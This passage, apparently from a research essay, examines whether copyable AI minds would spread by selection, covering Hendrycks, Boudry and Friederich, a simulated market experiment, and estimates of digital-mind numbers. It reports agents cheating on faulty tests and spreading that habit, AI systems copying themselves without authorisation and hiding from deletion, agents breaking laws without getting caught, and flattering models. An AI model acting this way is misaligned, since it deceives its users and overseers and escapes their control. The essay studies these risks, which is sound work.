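In the Hear This Idea interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi treated the Amish argument as open to debate and separate from the case of digital minds. We can infer little about digital minds from human estimates of heritability, because a copy starts out exactly as willing to copy itself as the original was. It can lose that willingness only later, through experience, persuasion or editing.

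The retention condition carries over to copyable minds, but with a different threshold. A copy needs only one parent, and the parent keeps running, so willing minds increase as long as they make copies faster than they turn against copying or lose their machines. Suppose each willing mind makes one copy a month, and then a tenth of all willing minds, including the new copies, turn permanently against copying. The number of willing minds grows by 80 percent a month. If the reluctant minds never copy themselves, willing minds settle at about 80 percent of the population. If half of the willing minds turned against copying each month, their number would stop growing and their share would fall.

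Each year, 5 percent of the minds willing to copy themselves could plausibly become unwilling, though it is hard to imagine half of them doing so every month. While copies double monthly, a loss of 5 percent a year would barely affect the result. It would matter much more once the hardware was full. If nobody ever lost a machine, willing minds would have nowhere to put new copies, and the loss would halve their number in less than 14 years. If 10 percent of all minds lost their machines each year and willing minds filled every vacancy, willing minds would settle at about two-thirds of the population. A rate of loss too small to notice during a boom could therefore decide which group is in the majority afterwards.

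Copyable minds have a remedy that Hutterite parents lacked, since a lineage can go back to an earlier saved state. But if the experienced members of the lineage have turned against copying, that state will stay unused unless an investor or another owner wants to run it and has the right to.

A fast takeover also seems to favour the willing copiers, because 20 months leaves them much less time to reconsider than 190 years would. But the minds might also run at a thousand times human speed, in which case one that ran for the whole 20 months would experience almost 1,700 years. That is more than enough time for the kind of change that took the Hutterites 30 years, unless the lineage kept replacing its members with fresh copies.

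The causes of the Hutterite decline only partly apply to copies. Copies do not marry late or need bedrooms, though a shortage of hardware could limit them much as a full colony limits a family. The parallel declines in India are more relevant. When conditions change for everyone, even the most fertile groups may have fewer children, and a new idea about what makes a good life could spread through many lineages in the same way. Copies of one mind might be especially susceptible to such an idea because they think alike. Selection would then favour any lineage unaffected by the idea.

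The Amish protect their habits partly by restricting phones, mass media and higher education. A lineage of willing copiers might find it hard to isolate itself this way without losing income. If it paid for its hardware by selling legal work to outsiders, its members would have to learn the law, talk to clients and keep up with the news, and many of the people they dealt with would think the members should stop copying themselves.

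## Whether AI systems reproduce in the way the argument requires

Amish parents decide how many children to have, and Hanson's uploads decide whether to accept an offer of copies, but an AI model does not decide how many copies of it run. A developer starts copies to serve its customers, and customers cause more copies to run by sending more work. If the developer has published the model's weights, anyone can download it and run as many copies as their hardware allows. These people also pay for the machines. As *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) points out, humans will at least initially choose which AI systems get computing resources, and therefore which lineages grow.

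The number of copies of a model that run therefore depends on demand for its work. Suppose one model favours unlimited copying of itself and a second would rather not be copied at all. If customers buy ten times as much work from the second, about ten times as many copies of it will run. Before any added training, the models that Hao and Ho tested were mostly unwilling to copy themselves. That reluctance would limit how many copies people run only if it affected the work, for example if a model refused to start the helper copies that a large task needed.

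No country appears to let an AI system own property, so whatever a model earns belongs to the person or company that runs it. Hanson's lawyer could save her wages or borrow against a copy's future earnings, but an AI agent with access to a bank account spends someone else's money.

In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry concludes that present models have no stake in their own spread. He argues that how well a deployed model deceives people has no effect on how many copies of it run in the future. That seems right for a single conversation but doubtful for a model as a whole. If flattering answers bring customers back, more copies of the flattering model will run next month, even if the model has no stake in its own spread. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly argues that people select AI for usefulness, which favours systems that slavishly please their users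 over systems that try to dominate them.

### The case that competition still produces selection

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in a 2023 paper that natural selection favours AIs over humans, and that it can work on AI systems even while humans build them. In his view, AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions because companies adapt them to different purposes, later systems resemble earlier ones, and people copy or imitate the ones that do best.

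Hendrycks expected this kind of selection to favour selfish systems, by which he meant systems whose behaviour spreads their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend it. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also make money illegally. If it earns more, other companies will imitate it. A company is also more likely to keep a system that would be disruptive to switch off than one it could easily replace.

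He thought competition would also lead companies to hand over more decisions to AI systems. A firm that let them manage bank accounts, direct other AI systems and hire staff could act faster than one that waited for human approval. A careful developer couldn't stop this alone, because less careful developers would take its customers.

Evolution sometimes favours animals that help others, but Hendrycks doubted that this would protect people. Animals help their relatives, and humans are not related to AI systems. Animals also return favours, but humans might have little to offer far more capable systems. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) gives a more hopeful answer for the period when AI systems still depend on people. In its model, behaviour that benefits humans reduces an AI lineage's immediate reproduction but can strengthen the people who support that lineage. A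 lineage that mixes helpful and self-directed behaviour can then grow faster in the long run than one that relies on either alone. That advantage would presumably disappear once AI systems no longer needed human support.

### Why selection by humans may resemble dog breeding

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that it must therefore produce selfishness. Dog breeding meets the same conditions, yet many breeds are meek, because people kill aggressive dogs or prevent them from breeding.

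Biologists usually call animals domesticated if humans control their reproduction. Boudry and Friederich consider current AI systems domesticated by that test, since people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. Domestication doesn't make the systems safe, since an army could select AI weapons for lethality, much as some breeders have selected dogs for fighting.

Boudry and Friederich also doubt that competition must make a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers want safety, regulators demand it and accidents are expensive. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. They acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has far more uses and engineers understand it less well. The comparison is also weaker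 for harms that customers can't see, because a company whose agent breaks the law without getting caught keeps both the profit and its reputation.

In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argue that human breeders could fail to select safe AI systems even if they tried. As the systems become more complex, they argue, testers will have to judge them by their outward behaviour and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry answers that dog breeders worked for millennia without knowing any genetics. But an AI system with an undetected flaw could be released as a million identical copies, which doesn't happen when a breeder misses a bad trait in one dog.

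Open weights make the comparison with breeding less exact. In a passage that Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Müller and his co-authors say that when many users copy and modify models, the process looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies that breeding by many people is still breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners shaped medieval crops and dog breeds without a central plan, and their different aims produced different varieties. He argues that this diversity makes one selfish type less likely to win everywhere.

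The comparison with domestication is a better answer to Hendrycks than to Hanson, because Hanson's uploads succeeded by doing good work for low pay and did not need to be aggressive. Investors who choose which minds to copy act much like breeders. Breeders who wanted cheap, obedient workers could produce a population like the one Hanson described even if none of its members wanted to multiply.

### An experiment in which agents went bankrupt

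*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a market determines which AI agents are copied. Each population had 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 with slightly different written instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent did the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers and received 100 units of currency for submitting any answer.

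One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. Another charged 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) that an agent wrote. The researchers replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose instructions were reworded from those of one of the five most profitable survivors. For comparison, they ran populations with no payments, in which they replaced two agents at random each round.

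| Condition | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per agent, first and last round | Final population descended from the leading founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 47% |
| Charge for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 93% |
| Random replacement | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 32% |

In eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, the whole final population descended from one founder. The agents didn't know the payment rules, received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not have been trying to multiply. A lineage can therefore take over without any preference for copying if its behaviour suits the rule that decides which agents get copied.

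The second market did not reward wrong answers, but agents that wrote less paid less and also did less of the working needed to get the sum right. Pilgrim and colleagues chose this task because they expected accuracy and token use to change together. In real markets, buyers might not know which useful traits they are losing by selecting for low prices. Luck has a large effect in a population of 20, which helps explain why one founder's descendants made up about a third of the population even under random replacement.

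### What would end human control of copying

Boudry and Friederich say that AI systems would "go feral", like domestic animals that escape and breed on their own, if they began copying themselves without human supervision. If the copies also varied and competed for computing time and money, selection would favour any inherited trait that helped them find machines and avoid deletion. A system's disposition to copy itself would then directly affect how many copies of it existed. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that such a competition would be dangerous.

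Müller and colleagues report that AI systems have copied themselves in tests, sometimes without authorisation. To keep running, a runaway copy would also have to steal computing time, or earn money and find someone willing to rent computers to it.

Trying to delete runaway copies could favour the ones that were hardest to find, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose one copy in a thousand hides well. A clean-up that deletes 99 percent of ordinary copies but only half of the well-hidden ones raises the hidden share from 0.1 percent to about 5 percent. A second clean-up raises it to about 71 percent. The two clean-ups would remove more than 99.9 percent of copies, so the outcome would depend on how quickly the survivors multiplied. Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, and doubts that either side would win permanently. He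 still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

AI systems that escaped human control would not necessarily evolve by blind selection. Boudry and Friederich point out that intelligent systems might plan their own evolution, choosing which traits to develop and which to remove. Such systems could then face the problems that Shulman and Hanson discussed for groups of uploads, such as keeping their copies loyal and deciding when to stop making more.

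Human control could also weaken without any AI escaping, if companies let agents decide how many copies to run. Suppose an agent starts 11 helpers for every task that needs ten, so the company pays for 10 percent more copies than its work requires. A manager who checked the bill would switch to a less wasteful agent, but the waste might continue if another copy of the same model checked the bill instead. Even then, rival companies with lower costs could take the company's business, so a small preference for extra copies would spread only if it cost little or brought some other advantage.

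Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need measurable criteria for distinguishing human-controlled breeding from open competition. They propose assessing the whole system around a model as well as the model's abilities. Two useful measurements for the population argument would be the fraction of copies that no person approved and the fraction of hardware that AI systems paid for without a human deciding to spend the money.

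### What a new model inherits

Copies of one AI model have identical weights, so they inherit its dispositions as exactly as copies of an upload would. Developers train the next model instead of copying the old one, so its inheritance is less exact. Hendrycks noted that some inheritance remains even when training starts from scratch, since developers reuse successful designs, data and training environments. They can also train a new model on an older model's output. But a particular disposition, such as a liking for making copies, survives only if the new training reproduces it.

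If half of an unusual disposition survives each round of training, only about 3 percent remains after five rounds. Developers who noticed a disposition could also deliberately remove or strengthen it.

Boudry and Friederich add that AI companies borrow ideas from competitors and make many large changes at once, so a new model may have many "parents", some of them from other companies. This weakens selection between lineages, because a successful improvement can spread to a less successful lineage. The less successful model's other dispositions may still be lost, since its company can discard most of the old model when it adopts a rival's improvement.

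Learning or design can change AI systems faster than selection does. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares three kinds of evolution in a mathematical model. Natural selection can be extremely slow when the best-adapted lineage starts out rare. Adaptation is faster if systems pass on improvements they have learned, and faster still if they also generate and choose their own variants, provided their learning works well enough. The same abilities could lead them to bad behaviour more quickly if they judge improvements by the wrong criteria.

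### How behaviour spreads between running agents

Agents can also pick up behaviour from one another without being copied. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents using six leading models. The agents had to solve programming problems that included one faulty test. An agent could pass the test only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

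When agents using one of the models worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see code from six neighbours. Forty-four percent of agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. The cheating spread even though every model's weights stayed fixed and cheaters got no extra copies.

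The habit did not always last. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat again on a new problem within the same conversation. But when a new agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, 39 percent cheated, close to the 32 percent among agents whose first problem had come with an empty record. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. Behavior also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

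A behaviour like this would last only if it kept reaching new agents through shared records, or reached the next model through its training data. A habit of starting unnecessary helper copies might spread this way, but so might a habit of avoiding them. Vaid tested only cheating on programming problems, so the experiments don't show which habit would spread more easily.

### Demand for digital minds

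If people continue to decide when to make copies, the number of digital minds will depend largely on human demand for them. Derek Shiller of the research organisation Rethink Priorities made two estimates of this number. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) counted AI systems that had enough, but not necessarily all, of five observable traits: stable goals, a consistent personality, the ability to act in a complex environment, the capacity to learn and grow, and general intelligence. Shiller left open whether these systems would have any experiences.

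Shiller first estimated demand by listing possible uses for digital minds, including virtual friends, secretaries, therapists, workers and robots, and estimating how many customers would adopt each one. The second method was to estimate supply. Shiller projected the growth of AI computing power, assumed that 0.01 percent of it would run digital minds in the moderate scenario and 0.1 percent in the optimistic one, and calculated how many minds that share could support.

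| Year | Demand, middle estimate | Demand, high estimate | Supply, moderate scenario | Supply, optimistic scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 2.3 billion | 44 million | 508 million |
| 2035 | 253 million | 20 billion | 532 million | 14 billion |
| 2045 | 874 million | 63 billion | 2.2 billion | 249 billion |

Shiller's model gives demand a 2.5 percent chance of exceeding the high estimate. Shiller concludes that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude. In the middle estimate, most are sociable products for consumers. Writing in 2025, Shiller did not expect virtual employees to be a large part of that estimate over the following decade. Vaid describes agent groups spreading rapidly at work during 2026, so the number of working agents may be growing sooner than Shiller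 expected. Many of these agents might still lack the stable personality or goals that would help them qualify as digital minds.

The number of AI minds depends on what makes two minds separate. If one model on one group of machines acts as a virtual friend to a hundred people, Shiller counts a hundred minds. Those minds might all have the same weights, so a few models could supply a large majority of the population, as a few lineages do in Hanson's scenario, but they would do so because customers chose them.

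Shiller found that computing power was unlikely to be a hard limit. Demand would probably stop growing first, because people might not want more digital minds or might be uncomfortable with them. If each virtual friend runs for six hours a week, as Shiller assumes, 100 million of them need only enough hardware to run about 3.6 million at once.

A population limited by demand need not reach the Malthusian condition, because it can stop growing before it runs out of machines. In the moderate scenario for 2045, meeting the middle estimate of demand would take only about 0.004 percent of all AI computing power. Minds that could pay for their own copies could then double almost 15 times before they filled every AI machine, though other users would bid for those machines long before that. This calculation assumes that each mind needs about as much computing power as Llama-2 7B, a small model from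 2023. If each needed a hundred times as much, there would be room for about eight doublings.

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in February and March 2025 about a narrower group of systems, namely computers capable of subjective experience, with a capacity for welfare at least roughly equal to a typical human's. Participants included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The median participant gave a 90 percent probability that such minds are possible in principle and 73 percent that someone will eventually create one.

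| Created by | Median probability |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |

Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds likely or important. Their figures also can't confirm Shiller's, because a system could have all five of Shiller's traits without having any experiences. The participants disagreed with Shiller about what digital minds would be for, as the median participant expected only 10 percent of them to be designed for social interaction with humans.

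Caviola and Saad asked participants to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median answers implied that digital minds' total capacity for welfare could match that of a billion humans within five years. Starting from one mind with a human's capacity, reaching that level would take about 30 doublings, or one every two months. Participants widely expected companies to lead production during the first decade. If they are right, a population growing that fast could still consist mainly of minds that companies had decided to make.
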